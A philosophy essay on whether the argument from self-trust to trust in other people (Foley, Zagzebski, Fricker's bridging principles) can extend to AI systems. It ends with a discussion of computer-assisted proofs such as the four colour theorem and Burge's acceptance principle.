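# Can Trust Based on Similarity to Oneself Extend to AI Systems?

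## The argument from trust in oneself to trust in other people

Epistemic self-trust is a person's reliance on their own perception, memory and reasoning without independent proof that these are reliable. Everyone has some of it. Several philosophers, most fully the Americans Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski, have argued that anyone who trusts their own mind must, to be consistent, extend some trust to other people, because other people's minds are similar. Defenders of this similarity argument had human beings in mind. AI systems now answer many of the questions people once asked each other, and they may work very differently from a human mind. It is an open question whether the argument can cover them, or whether trust in a machine has to rest entirely on its results.

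Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar city asks a passer-by where the nearest hospital is, and the passer-by points left. A navigation program she has never used also shows a route to the left. She doesn't know how accurate either has been in the past. It seems natural for her to take the passer-by's word unless something looks wrong. Does the program deserve the same default trust?

Philosophers call the default in this example prima facie trust: accepting what a source says unless there is a reason against it. A defeater is a reason that cancels this default. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, identifies two kinds of defeater, conclusive evidence against the claim and evidence that the source is incompetent on the topic. The visitor's default trust is defeated if she can see the hospital on her right, or if the passer-by turns out to be a lost tourist. A universalist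 about other people's beliefs holds that someone's believing a claim is itself a reason to believe it, unless there is a defeater. An egoist counts it as a reason only given evidence that the person is reliable on the matter. Foley and Zagzebski are both universalists of some kind. The record-only view holds that trust in a machine can rest only on its track record (the scored history of its past judgments), so it is in effect egoism about machines.

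### Why nobody can certify their own mind

The argument starts from a limit on self-knowledge. People check a memory against a photograph, a glance against a second look, or a friend's report against their own reasoning, but each check uses some faculty whose reliability they have to take for granted. Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, concludes that no one has an external standpoint from which to test their faculties as a whole. She also agrees with the philosopher William Alston that no basic faculty, taken singly, has a non-circular guarantee of reliability, but her argument needs only the claim about the whole set.

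Fricker rejects the similarity argument, but she thinks it is indisputable that we cannot prove our faculties reliable without relying on them, at least for what she calls the core faculties. To follow such a proof, we would need to see that each step holds and keep the earlier steps in short-term memory, and those are the abilities whose reliability is in question. The case is a little less clear for perception, because a proof of its reliability from pure reasoning is at least conceivable, though she accepts that nobody has one.

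A circular check is still better than none. Many beliefs fail such checks, and a person whose memories and perceptions routinely contradicted each other would be much worse off than most of us. But passing the checks cannot show that the whole system represents the world accurately.

Foley (2001), in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, reviews the main attempts to escape this problem. Descartes argued that a good God would not let our clearest ideas mislead us, but he needed clear ideas to establish that God exists. Classical foundationalists such as Russell and Ayer looked for basic beliefs immune from error on which to build everything else, a programme that most epistemologists have since given up. Donald Davidson argued that the nature of belief rules out massive error, because in simple cases a belief's object must also be its cause. Foley replies that defending any such theory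 takes intricate reasoning, which a sceptic can doubt. He also rejects the popular retort that sceptics refute themselves by using the faculties they attack. A sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties are reliable and then try to show that, rigorously used, they produce evidence against their own reliability.

Foley's case for continuing to trust oneself depends on his definition of rational belief. He counts a belief as rational if it would stand up to the believer's own most severe criticism, given the aim of having accurate and comprehensive beliefs. Gelfert (2005), reviewing the book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, stresses that this test is hypothetical, so nobody passes it simply by never criticising themselves. A person has done the best anyone can do if she reflects carefully and her picture of the world includes an account of how she formed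 it on which it would be mostly true. She still has no guarantee that it is true, because a brain in a vat, fed a perfect illusion, could meet this standard equally well and be wrong about nearly everything. This is why Foley speaks of an intellectual leap of faith.

Fricker sees two weaknesses in this argument. First, Foley says little about why people may use their faculties before the reflection is finished. Fricker's own reason is that nobody has an obligation to refrain from what they cannot avoid. Second, she thinks he is too optimistic about how the reflection will turn out. He discusses psychological studies in which people commit systematic fallacies and concludes that people must learn to do better, but someone else might conclude that the studies cast doubt on the faculties.

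Zagzebski makes a stronger claim for self-trust, that it doesn't need the support of reasons because without it nothing would count as a reason. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to commentators, Zagzebski (2017) says that a reason is just what a conscientiously self-reflective person sees as indicating that a belief is true. Being conscientious means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. She holds that the only test a person has for a belief is whether it survives such reflection, now and later. Her critics raised the case of a father who cannot accept that his son died in a war and who restores his inner harmony by discarding all the evidence. Zagzebski answers that he is no longer trying to get the truth about his son, so he fails the test however untroubled he feels.

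In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) grants that she has no solution to the sceptical paradox and has shown only that, on her conception of rationality, the sceptic is less rational than the person who trusts herself. In *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), Fricker identified five arguments for self-trust in a single chapter of Zagzebski's book. One of them rests on an account of rationality as the removal of inner conflict, which Fricker disputed. This dispute matters less for the next step than it may seem, because the similarity argument assumes only that people trust their own minds before they have any proof that their minds are reliable, and that they are not irrational to do so.

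### Foley's argument and its two grounds

Foley restated his case for trusting others in *Universal Intellectual Trust* (2012), an article in the journal *Episteme*. The article opens with how much people accept from strangers, such as directions, warnings and the contents of books. His explanation of why this is reasonable has five steps.

1. I trust my own faculties and the opinions they produce, although I cannot defend their reliability without begging the question.
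2. This trust is reasonable, because rationality does not require such a defence.
3. I have good reason to think that other people form opinions with intellectual equipment broadly like mine, and that much the same influences shaped their opinions and my own.
4. If I trust one source by default, and I know that another resembles it in the respects that matter for getting things right, I am inconsistent if I refuse the other the same default.
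5. So I am under rational pressure to trust other people's opinions by default.

Step 4 is a bridging principle, a rule that extends trust from oneself to another person because of a stated similarity. Foley writes only of pressure to trust others and a risk of inconsistency, and never claims that a person who trusts only herself contradicts herself outright. Gelfert nevertheless reads him as arguing that people are obliged to trust one another, not merely entitled to. There is also some doubt about how much belief the default licenses. Fricker takes Foley to mean that another person's undefeated belief is enough for full acceptance, but notes that some of his statements fit a weaker reading, on which such a belief is only some evidence.

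Step 3 contains two separate grounds, and one covers more people than the other. The first, shared faculties, is that other people perceive, remember and reason with faculties like mine. Foley finds broad commonalities of this kind "across times and cultures", so this ground covers more or less the whole species. The second, shared origin, is that other people got their opinions from parents, siblings, teachers and the surrounding culture, as I did. This ground covers fewer people. Fricker remarks that on one interpretation it supports trusting the people one went to school with, but not just anyone. Gelfert wonders whether it covers even a single modern country, given how fragmented Western societies have become, although he concedes that testimony works remarkably well between very different groups.

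Zagzebski points out that shared origin also has a logical weakness. Suppose I am reliable and got 90 per cent of my beliefs from a certain group of people. It does not follow that the group is reliable, because its members may have taught me a more accurate selection of their beliefs. To use invented numbers, suppose they hold 1,000 beliefs, 600 of them true, and teach me 300, of which 290 are true. About 97 per cent of what they taught me is then true, but only about 44 per cent of their other beliefs are. Zagzebski therefore drops shared origin and relies only on shared faculties. Her criticism will matter again for language models, whose training text comes largely from people.

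Both grounds are facts about how human beings happen to be. Foley does not hold that other people's opinions are credible in every possible world, unlike philosophers such as Tony Coady, who argued that a public language could not exist unless testimony were generally reliable. In a world where other thinkers had quite different minds and histories, a person could consistently trust only herself. *Defeasibility, Trust, and the Priority Thesis* (2006), a short discussion of Foley in the journal *Dialogue*, notes that he considers trusting only oneself logically possible but thinks the pressure to trust others is "extremely difficult" to avoid in practice.

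The believer must also know the facts about this similarity. Foley always considers how things look to someone who wants to be safe from her own criticism, and a similarity she knows nothing about cannot give her grounds to criticize herself. As Fricker reconstructs the argument, a person uses her faculties, gradually builds up a theory of the world, and finds that it includes other people who think as she does. This discovery puts her under pressure to trust them. A castaway who had grown up alone and met her first stranger would be under no such pressure until she had learned something about him.

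This gives Foley a position between two older ones. Hume's followers held that people should accept testimony only as far as their own experience shows it to be reliable. Gelfert explains that one person's first-hand experience is far too limited to show this, and anyone who adds other people's experience is already relying on testimony. Followers of Thomas Reid held that everyone has a basic entitlement to believe what others tell them, which Foley regards as a principle brought in out of desperation. His own default of trusting others needs no special principle about testimony, because it rests on the trust people already have in themselves. *Self-Trust*, his later handbook chapter, describes that trust as radiating outward.

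### What disagreement does

Trusting other people's opinions by default would be impractical if we had to give every contrary opinion as much weight as our own. Gelfert divides Foley's treatment of this problem into three theses. According to the credibility thesis, other people's opinions give me a prima facie reason to believe what they believe. Under the priority thesis, my holding a conflicting opinion defeats that reason. Under the special reasons thesis, I should still defer if I have grounds to think the other person is in a better position than I am to judge the matter.

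If the visitor has no idea where the hospital is, the passer-by's word is enough reason to go left. If she remembers passing it on her right, his word no longer gives her a reason, and she may go right. But if he is wearing a paramedic's uniform, she should probably go left despite her memory. The default of trusting other people therefore matters mostly when the listener has no view of her own.

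The priority thesis fits poorly with the argument that leads up to it. If I trust the passer-by because his mind is like mine, it is not obvious why my opinion should prevail merely because it is mine. Zagzebski, by contrast, holds that a person has no rational basis for trusting herself more than others she perceives to be equally well placed. Disagreement with them therefore creates a conflict within her self-trust, between trust in her own judgment and the trust in others that her self-trust commits her to. Zagzebski offers no formula for resolving this conflict.

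### Zagzebski's version

Zagzebski set out her argument at length in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). The review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents it as an argument from consistency: we are rationally committed to trusting ourselves and to treating like cases alike, and other people have faculties like ours, so we are committed to trusting them. In the passage that Fricker quotes, the presumption goes to "others who share my faculties", whom Zagzebski identifies with virtually all other human beings. Elsewhere in the book, as the review quotes her, she extends it to "any other person". The broader phrase causes no problem as long as every person we meet is human. When the question is about a machine, the narrower phrase has to be used, because the argument depends on shared faculties.

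Her 2013 paper works through the reasoning in more detail by arguing an egoist out of one position after another. Zagzebski observes that trusting myself involves both assuming that my faculties are reliable and actually relying on them. Consistency requires me to make the same assumption about others who have the same faculties, but it does not require me to rely on them, just as I can think two clocks equally accurate and consult only one. Someone who stops there is consistent, but she is refusing what she regards as a good means to the truth simply because it belongs to somebody else, so she cares more about her own faculties than about being right. Zagzebski calls this ethical egoism in the realm of the intellect.

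Suppose instead that the egoist does care about the truth. At first she never treats another person's belief as a reason for her own. She then finds out, through her own eyes and powers of induction, that some people are reliable, just as she finds out that grass will grow. She sees that she is permitted to believe them, and that she ought to when she has no reason not to. She now takes other people's beliefs into account whenever she has evidence that they are reliable, but she is still what Zagzebski calls a weak egoist. The last step starts from her trust in herself. She trusted herself when she was being conscientious before she had any evidence, because she needed her faculties to gather it. If other people have similar powers, are in similar circumstances and take equal care, she has no basis for holding them to a stricter standard than herself.

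Only the last step depends on similarity. The earlier steps rest on evidence of reliability, and a person could apply them to a barometer, or to the navigation program after using it for a month. On the first day, only the last step would distinguish the passer-by from the program.

The resulting presumption is weak. Zagzebski writes that another person's belief always gives some reason to share it, and a stronger one if that person formed the belief conscientiously, but that other considerations can defeat this reason, perhaps easily. Charity Anderson objected that such a weak principle would rarely change what anyone believes. Zagzebski stayed neutral on how often it would, but defended the difference in attitude between the universalist, who approaches other minds as "Innocent until proven guilty", and the egoist, who asks them to prove their innocence first. The reason is also stronger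 when more people share the belief, provided that they are independent. If a million people all took a belief from one source, their agreement may give no more reason to accept it than the source's word alone.

Fricker names Keith Lehrer, who wrote *Self-Trust* (1997), together with Foley and Zagzebski as a defender of the view that trust in others is a rational outgrowth of trust in oneself. Allan Gibbard made a related argument in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) about judgments of what it makes sense to do and to feel. Unlike Zagzebski, who argues from people's faculties, Gibbard argues from the origin of these judgments. Other people have influenced them since childhood, so a person who gave that influence no authority would have little reason left to trust her own judgments.

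### Trust and reliance

One might try to settle the question about machines more quickly by arguing that people can only rely on them, never trust them. Reliance and trust do differ. Reliance is acting or believing on the assumption that something will perform as expected. I rely on my car to have enough petrol for the next hundred miles, to use Fricker's example, and I need not suppose that the car has any concern for me. Trust between people often involves more. If you promise to water my garden and I count on you to keep your word, I expect you to be moved by the promise and by knowing that I depend on it. I can even rely on someone to be untrustworthy, as when I tell a notorious gossip a secret, under a vow of silence, because I want it to spread.

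Wrongly distrusting someone also differs morally from misjudging their reliability. Katherine Hawley observed, in a passage cited in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020), that someone who discovers she has wrongly distrusted a person owes an apology, which she does not normally owe for merely misjudging reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust treats trust between persons as arguably the dominant paradigm, and lists trust in institutions and trust in oneself among the other kinds.

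The trust that the similarity argument starts from is closer to reliance. Nobody thinks their own eyesight cares about them or has made them a promise. Fricker says that self-trust involves no reciprocal trust, and that the word "trust" fits only because the reliance goes beyond the evidence. Zagzebski adds an attitude of confidence, meaning the absence of doubt, and holds that trust in general is more than reliance, but for the purposes of her 2013 paper she uses "trustworthy" and "reliable" interchangeably. If the argument extends any trust to other people, it is this default reliance. So a program would be excluded if it lacked the relevant similarity, but a lack of goodwill, supposing it has none, is no reason to exclude it.

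### A being with different faculties

Zagzebski's considered statement is that I have some reason to share the belief of someone "whose faculties are relevantly similar to mine", if I trust the respects in which we are similar. The last condition is easy to overlook. If a colour-blind man learns that another witness to the colour of a car is colour-blind in the same way, this gives him no reason to share the witness's belief, because he has learned not to trust his own colour vision.

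Step 3 of the argument is false of a being that does not perceive, remember or reason with anything like human faculties, so nothing follows about whether to trust or distrust such a being by default. In the argument, similarity is a sufficient ground for a presumption of trust, and it would be a fallacy to conclude that whatever lacks the similarity deserves suspicion. Different faculties may be better ones. A tracker dog follows scents that its handler cannot detect, and the handler is right to go where it leads, having learned to do so by watching how often it found what they were looking for.

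Someone can therefore consistently be a universalist about human beings and hold the record-only view about machines. But the similarity argument doesn't prove the record-only view, because there might be another reason to trust machines by default. If the visitor accepts the argument, she has a reason to believe the passer-by before she knows anything about his past answers. The argument gives her no such reason to believe the program, but it also gives her no reason to doubt it.

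## Fricker's objection and what the argument would need to cover machines

Fricker thinks that the similarity argument gives the visitor no reason to believe the passer-by either. In her 2014 paper she looks for a principle by which trusting one's own mind would oblige one to trust other people, and she concludes that nobody has found one. People learn whom to trust, and about what, by ordinary observation, which only occasionally involves comparing others with themselves. She states five bridging principles, BP1 to BP5, and considers how much each would help anyone decide whom to trust.

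Fricker distinguishes two versions of the similarity argument. One starts from a person's belief that her faculties are reliable, and the other from the mere fact that she relies on them. The two differ because a person can rely on her eyes and memory without having any opinion about their reliability, or even while doubting it, as a sceptic does. Fricker thinks Foley's text allows both readings.

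### Starting from a belief in one's own reliability

According to BP1, if my own faculties are reliable, so are those of anyone sufficiently similar to me in the respects that matter for reliability. Fricker accepts this as true on reflection alone. But BP1 leaves open which respects matter. If the only respect that matters is having reliable faculties, BP1 amounts to the claim that anyone with reliable faculties has reliable faculties. The visitor would then have to know that the passer-by was reliable before she could apply the principle, so it would not help her find that out.

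Under BP2, which is more specific, if certain properties of mine explain why I am reliable, then any other individual with those properties is very probably reliable too, and I may, or should, give their beliefs prima facie trust. Fricker specifies in a footnote that the properties must be a cause of my reliability. She adds that a lawlike correlation would strictly be enough, but she doubts that anyone could firmly establish one without a causal explanation.

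Fricker accepts BP2 and gives a case where it works. If I had very good science teaching at school and a colleague went to the same school, I can trust her about chemistry. But I must first have found out that I am reliable about chemistry, that the teaching explains my reliability, and that my colleague had the same teaching. Any of these could have turned out false. BP2 does not cover my colleague's opinions on other subjects. It also does not guarantee that there is anyone to trust, because a person who explores the world with her own faculties might find that she is alone in it, or that everyone else is hopelessly unreliable by her standards.

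Fricker also considers two principles that would make these findings unnecessary. BP3 says that if I am reliable, so is any other normal member of my species, and BP4 says the same of any other rational thinker and agent. BP4 would extend the argument to machines, if they count as rational thinkers and agents. She finds it entirely implausible that either principle is true independently of experience. She believes that any being that thinks and acts must be able to form simple perceptual beliefs reliably in at least some environment, but this falls far short of being reliable overall.

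### What shared human equipment secures

Foley's appeal to shared faculties fits BP2: I am reliable because of my basic human equipment, other people have the same equipment, and so they are reliable too. Fricker agrees that people share this equipment but denies that it explains their reliability on the questions that matter. She thinks it makes them reliable only about "very dull everyday stuff", such as the obvious features of their surroundings or the fact that they have bodies. Beyond that, on her view, reliability depends on how each person has trained and used the equipment, and on qualities that vary between people, such as carefulness, good judgment and specialist knowledge.

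Fricker points out that what people choose to say is riskier to accept than most of what they believe, because they mostly mention what is surprising, and surprising beliefs are more often false. People rarely need to ask one another about dull matters. They ask what happened at an important meeting, or which laptop is the best value on a small budget. People can also lie, though they may take more care over what they assert than over what they privately believe.

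Fricker's own rule is that if I have no firm view on a matter, I should accept someone's opinion when I have evidence that they are expert on it. If I do have a firm view, I should give it up when I have evidence that they are more expert than I am. This evidence often involves no comparison with myself. I can trust my doctor because I know he went to an excellent medical school, although I never studied there and could not diagnose anything. I expect people who have lived in Australia to know about its roads and weather. By the same reasoning, the visitor should believe the passer-by if the passer-by seems to live in the city, and the passer-by's human memory would be only part of the reason.

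Defenders of the similarity argument can point out that Fricker is attacking the version of universalism that licenses full acceptance, not Zagzebski's weaker presumption. Suppose the visitor knows nothing about the stranger except that he is an adult who believes the hospital is to the left. People don't usually form such beliefs at random, and he has probably seen the building or a sign. Fricker admits that human faculties are good enough for noticing and remembering such everyday things, so his belief is better than a guess. This reply is weaker for matters that require training, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, because ordinary eyesight and memory explain little of an expert's success there. Shared faculties seem to support a presumption that weakens as the question gets further from everyday experience.

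A defender could also answer that the argument already accounts for individual differences, since equal care is one of Zagzebski's conditions for trusting others as much as oneself. That condition covers the carefulness that Fricker treats as idiosyncratic. But the visitor would then have to find out whether the stranger is careful and well placed to know, which is close to what Fricker recommends.

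The best reply is that much of our evidence for trusting people comes from other people. Most of what I know about my doctor's medical school, for example, I learned from others. Fricker concedes that everyone goes through an early period of uncritically believing what others teach them, and that a person can therefore find evidence for trusting particular people but not for her trust in people as a whole. A defender can say that the trust left without evidence is trust by default. Fricker replies that she is reconstructing what justifies people's beliefs, not describing how they acquired them, but it is hard to see how the reconstruction could avoid using what they learned in that early period. So nobody can hold a record-only view about human beings in general. It is at least possible to hold one about machines, because a person could refuse to believe anything a machine produces until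 people she trusts have checked its answers.

### The rickety bridge

The other version of the argument starts from the mere fact that people rely on their own faculties. It uses BP5, the principle that if you trust your own faculties, you should trust those of anyone whose faculties are relevantly similar.

Fricker explains the idea with the example of a teacher who catches several children stealing from a stationery cupboard. She is unsure whether the offence deserves punishment or only a telling-off. But if she punishes one child by withholding the usual sweets, she must in fairness punish the others, even if punishing the first was a mistake. Similarly, I might have no view on whether human faculties are reliable, but if I rely on mine, and other people's are on a par with them, I should rely on theirs. BP5 would require me only to treat other people as if they were reliable, not to believe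 that they are.

Fricker's first objection is the one she made to Foley's use of BP2, that other people are not on a par with me merely because they are human. Her second would apply even if they were. Suppose a predator chases me to a ravine, and the only way across is a rickety bridge. I have no evidence that it will hold me, but I will certainly die if I stay, so I cross. Later I come to another bridge that looks just as rotten, and nothing is chasing me. I am not inconsistent if I refuse to cross it, however similar the two bridges are, because I no longer have the reason I had for crossing the first.

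Fricker compares self-trust to crossing the first bridge. I may use my own faculties because I have no alternative, but I do have an alternative to believing other people. She therefore thinks BP5 fails as a general principle, not only as applied to the actual world.

Rachel Fraser and Stephen Schiffer objected to the example, suggesting that I rely only on there being some chance that the bridge will hold my weight, which makes crossing it a sensible gamble. Fricker answers that I rely on its holding my weight because nothing less will get me across. If Fraser and Schiffer were right, the bridge would be a poor model for self-trust, because people who believe their eyes are not usually gambling on them.

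One might also object that trust in others is as inescapable as trust in oneself. Fricker accepts that trust in others may be natural but says that we can suspend it, on particular occasions and across whole situations. She cites the psychologist Paul Harris, who reports experiments in which quite young children rejected an authoritative adult's statement because it conflicted with what they perceived. These experiments show that a child can disbelieve an adult about something she can see for herself, but not that anyone could manage without other people's word about everything else, which Fricker would need for a complete contrast between trust in others and trust in oneself. For the bridge example, though, she needs only the weaker point that one can refuse to believe this stranger about this hospital but cannot refuse to use one's own mind.

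Zagzebski grants this much, and she accuses those who still refuse of putting their own faculties ahead of the truth. That charge does not obviously apply to the person at the second bridge, who refuses to cross because it looks rotten and would refuse even if she had built it herself.

Fricker and Zagzebski disagree here because they understand self-trust differently. In Fricker's example, I step onto the bridge without believing that it will hold. Zagzebski defines self-trust as having the same confidence in my faculties that I would have if I had independent proof of their reliability. Applied to the example, her definition means that I would cross the first bridge as calmly as if an engineer had certified it. If I felt that way about the first bridge and saw that the second was built in the same way, refusing the second would be arbitrary. Fricker could reply that being chased by a predator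 justifies crossing the bridge but not feeling confident about it.

If Zagzebski is right that nothing counts as a reason without self-trust, then the rule that confidence must always wait for evidence cannot be the most basic one. Fricker quotes a passage from Zagzebski's book that makes this point and describes its conclusion as similar to her own. But the point does not settle how much trust we owe others. I need my own faculties to collect any evidence, including evidence about the passer-by, but I don't need his. Fricker thinks this difference is relevant, while Zagzebski thinks it doesn't justify holding him to a stricter standard than myself.

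Zagzebski also distinguishes two kinds of reason. Deliberative reasons are states of a person's mind that indicate to her that something is true, including trust in herself and in others. Theoretical reasons are facts connected by logic or probability to the truth of a claim, including most evidence. Zagzebski says in her 2017 reply that anyone can consider a theoretical reason, and that the two kinds do not add up to a single total. A track record is a theoretical reason. On this view, the passer-by's belief gives the visitor a deliberative reason to go left from the start, while the program can give her only theoretical reasons until she has some ground for trusting it as she trusts herself. The distinction does not imply that the deliberative reason is stronger.

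The disagreement over whether trust in myself supports trust in others matters less for machines than for people. Even if Zagzebski is right, my confidence in my own faculties extends only to faculties that share the features that make mine reliable. Someone has to find out what those features are and whether a given machine has them.

### Trust as something we owe to others

Fricker suspects that the similarity argument is attractive partly for a moral reason. If I accept chocolate on some days and refuse it on others for no reason, I fail to treat like cases alike, but nobody minds. It does matter when a teacher punishes one child and lets another off for the same offence, because children have a claim to fair treatment. Fricker concludes that we must treat like cases alike only when those affected have some value of their own. Perhaps, then, someone who trusts only herself fails to give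 other people the respect they deserve.

She uses this idea to build what she considers the best case for universalism. I learn from observation that other human beings have the basic equipment for acquiring knowledge. Once I know this, respect requires me to treat them as reliable until I have specific evidence against them, as British law presumes a defendant innocent. Fricker suggests that this may be Zagzebski's real view. Parts of Zagzebski's 2014 replies fit the suggestion, since she praises universalism for making people humble and leading them to see others as equals and partners in the search for truth. But her 2013 argument is about a person who wants the truth, and that person has a reason not to ignore a good source, whether or not she respects anyone.

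Fricker rejects the respect reading because a reason to believe something has to bear on whether it is true. If a friend tells me that she has posted my letter, it may be loyal and polite to believe her, but my loyalty does not make it more likely that the letter is in the post. Citing an article by Pamela Hieronymi, Fricker calls such considerations the wrong kind of reason. They might be reasons to try to make myself believe her, which is a different matter. Fricker adds that I can respect people's opinions without accepting them, by listening carefully, being ready to reconsider my own view, and looking into their credentials.

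She also notes that the respect reading does not depend on self-trust. If I owe other people belief, I owe it whether or not I trust myself. That view is closer to the philosopher Tyler Burge's principle that we should by default accept what others tell us than to anything Foley says.

The respect reading covers machines only if we owe them respect. Fricker mentions a narrow version, on which we owe respect to members of our own species, and a wide version, on which we owe it to all rational agents. The narrow version excludes every machine. The wide version would include an AI system that was a rational agent in the relevant sense, but whether any system is one is disputed. Settling that dispute would not tell the visitor whom to ask for directions. She owes a lost tourist as much respect as a paramedic, but should still ask the paramedic where the hospital is. Most people would say she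 owes the navigation program no respect, yet it may give better directions than either of them.

### Trusting oneself and not only one's faculties

The discussion so far has treated self-trust as reliance on one's faculties. On a richer account, trusting yourself epistemically is the same kind of thing as trusting another person. I can count on a friend who has promised to water my garden to care about what I need, and feel let down if she carelessly fails. I can take the same attitude toward myself. I rely on my eyes and memory, but also on myself to decide what to look into, weigh conflicting evidence and watch for bias. I can care whether I get the answer right, and reproach myself for a sloppy mistake. A child who does as little homework as he can get away with relies on himself but does not trust himself in this sense.

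On the richer account, someone who cares about knowing the truth and holds herself to high expectations in pursuing it tends to put in more effort, and so to learn more, than someone who merely relies on herself. Foley and Zagzebski's own work gives some support for this, because the critical reflection and conscientiousness they ask for come from the person, not from her eyesight or memory.

If the richer account is right, part of what makes me reliable may be that I care about getting things right and hold myself responsible for mistakes. BP2 would then extend my trust only to others who do the same. Many adults do, at least on matters important to them. There is no sign that a navigation program holds itself to any standard, although the people who maintain it may. The richer account therefore makes it harder to extend trust from oneself to a machine, but does not rule it out. On that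 account, we still cannot form beliefs without relying on our faculties, and some kinds of reliability depend very little on care. For example, I recognise my sister's face at once without trying to be accurate.

### Applying BP2 to an AI system

Fricker does not discuss machines, so applying BP2 to them goes beyond anything she proposes. BP2 can extend to machines because it covers "any other individual" with the right properties, not only human beings. If certain properties explain why I am reliable on a topic, and an AI system has those properties, then the system is very probably reliable on that topic too. Whether this gives anyone a reason to trust a particular system depends on three questions.

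1. Which properties explain my reliability on this topic?
2. Does the system have them?
3. Could other properties produce reliability just as well?

The first question has to be about a particular topic because, as Fricker argued, the faculties people share make them reliable only on everyday matters. I must also be reliable on that topic myself. I cannot use BP2 to extend trust from myself to a machine that diagnoses illness, because I cannot diagnose illness. I could instead start from a doctor's reliability and ask which of her properties the machine shares, but that argument would rest on trust in the doctor rather than in myself.

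The answer also depends on how finely we describe the properties. Suppose the visitor is good at finding her way around her home town. If we say she is reliable because certain cells in her brain store the layout, no computer program has that property. If we say she is reliable because she has some accurate source of information, any accurate program has that property, and the principle becomes as trivial as BP1. A useful description falls between these. She might be reliable because she stores a detailed and correct layout of the streets, updates it when a road closes, and can work out a route from it. A program could have all three properties, and BP2 would then support trusting it for routes in that town, although it cannot see and has never walked there.

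The second question is harder to answer for a machine than for a person. We know a great deal about human perception and memory and can assume that a stranger has both, but we cannot assume anything similar about an unfamiliar program. Agreement between its answers and mine is not enough, because different processes can give the same answers on familiar cases and different ones elsewhere. To learn whether the program updates its map, the visitor would have to look at how it works, ask someone who knows, or test it just after a road has closed. If the program is opaque, meaning that people cannot in practice follow how it gets from input to output, only testing may be left. In such tests, the visitor checks for particular properties as well as counting correct answers.

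The third question arises because BP2 gives one sufficient condition for being reliable and does not rule out others. A person multiplies large numbers with memorised tables and a pencil, while a pocket calculator uses electronic circuits. Someone who understands the circuits can see why they give correct answers, so she can trust a new calculator that has no track record of its own, and her trust does not depend on its being like her. So if the answer to the third question is yes, and somebody can explain why, the record-only view is false of that machine.

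A defender of the record-only view might reply that we trust such explanations only because machines built on the same principles have worked. The same could be said of Fricker's doctor, since an excellent medical school is presumably one whose graduates have treated patients well. But evidence about other machines or doctors is not the track record of this one, and it helps us only if we have grounds to think that this one resembles them in the properties that made them succeed. For that we need the kind of knowledge BP2 requires, but about similarity to a trusted machine instead of to oneself.

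The visitor to the unfamiliar city cannot yet apply BP2 to the navigation program. She may know what makes her reliable about routes at home, but she does not know whether the program has a correct and current map of this city or some other way of finding a good route. If she learns that it uses the same map data as a program she has relied on for years, she has a reason to follow its directions before it has given her a correct answer.

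## Computer proofs: accepting results no person can check by hand

A new pocket calculator deserves trust if someone understands why its circuits give correct answers. Mathematicians rely on computers in much harder cases, when the computer performs more steps than any person could repeat. The proof of the four colour theorem was the first such case to draw philosophers' attention.

### What Appel and Haken's program did

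According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, as long as each country is in one piece. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 at the University of Illinois.

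Their proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours. One of these maps must have the fewest countries, so four colours are enough for every smaller map. If this smallest map included a country with only three neighbours, we could merge that country with one of them, colour the smaller map that results, and then restore the country. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for it, so the map would not need five. The smallest map therefore cannot include such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out.

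Appel and Haken listed arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in any smallest counterexample to the four-colour theorem, and showed that every arrangement on the list was reducible. The list had roughly 1,500 to 1,900 entries, depending on the version. For each arrangement, a computer worked through the possible colourings of the surrounding ring of countries, checking whether each could be extended inwards, if necessary after some recolouring. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings, even counting those that differ only by a swap of colours as one. A mathematician could check the reasoning behind the program and a few of the cases, but nobody could check them all by hand.

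Appel and Haken wrote that their proof's length and unprecedented use of computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to it. For years there were unfounded rumours that someone had found an error or that someone had independently checked the whole proof. Thomas describes a newer proof that relies on the same ideas. Its list of arrangements is shorter, at 633 according to the encyclopedia article *Four color theorem*, but still too long to check by hand.

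In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can check that each step follows. Tymoczko thought that Appel and Haken's proof had a gap, which they filled with the results of "a well-thought-out experiment". They ran a program on a physical machine and observed what it printed. He concluded that mathematicians could know the theorem only a posteriori, from experience, and could be no more confident in it than in the computer and the program. The dispute that followed drew on Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments (Secco and Pereira 2017).

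Even if Tymoczko is right, the mathematicians trusted the program because they knew what it was supposed to compute and why that computation would settle the question, not because it had a track record in the ordinary sense. Nobody could check its past results on reducibility against known answers. Experience gave them evidence that the machine had carried out its instructions.

### Burge's argument from intelligible messages

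One can reply to Tymoczko that ordinary proofs also depend on something fallible. Following a long proof requires remembering the earlier steps, and we learn from experience whether memory is reliable, yet few people conclude that long proofs are experiments. Tyler Burge built an account of testimony on a comparison with memory in *Content Preservation* (1993), and extended it to mathematics done with computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that memory makes earlier steps available without being one of the reasons for the conclusion. He thought that hearing or reading words can play a similar role when someone tells us something.

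The central claim is Burge's Acceptance Principle. As Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, formulates it, a person has a default right to accept as true whatever she takes to be presented as true. Burge calls such a right an entitlement. She can have it without being able to give reasons for it, and without first showing that people are generally reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the argument in three steps:

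1. Speech and writing are signs of propositional thought, meaning thought whose content can be true or false.
2. Propositional thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. Rational sources can be relied on to present the truth.

The listener does not have to go through these steps. They explain why she is entitled to believe what she understands, unless she has a reason not to.

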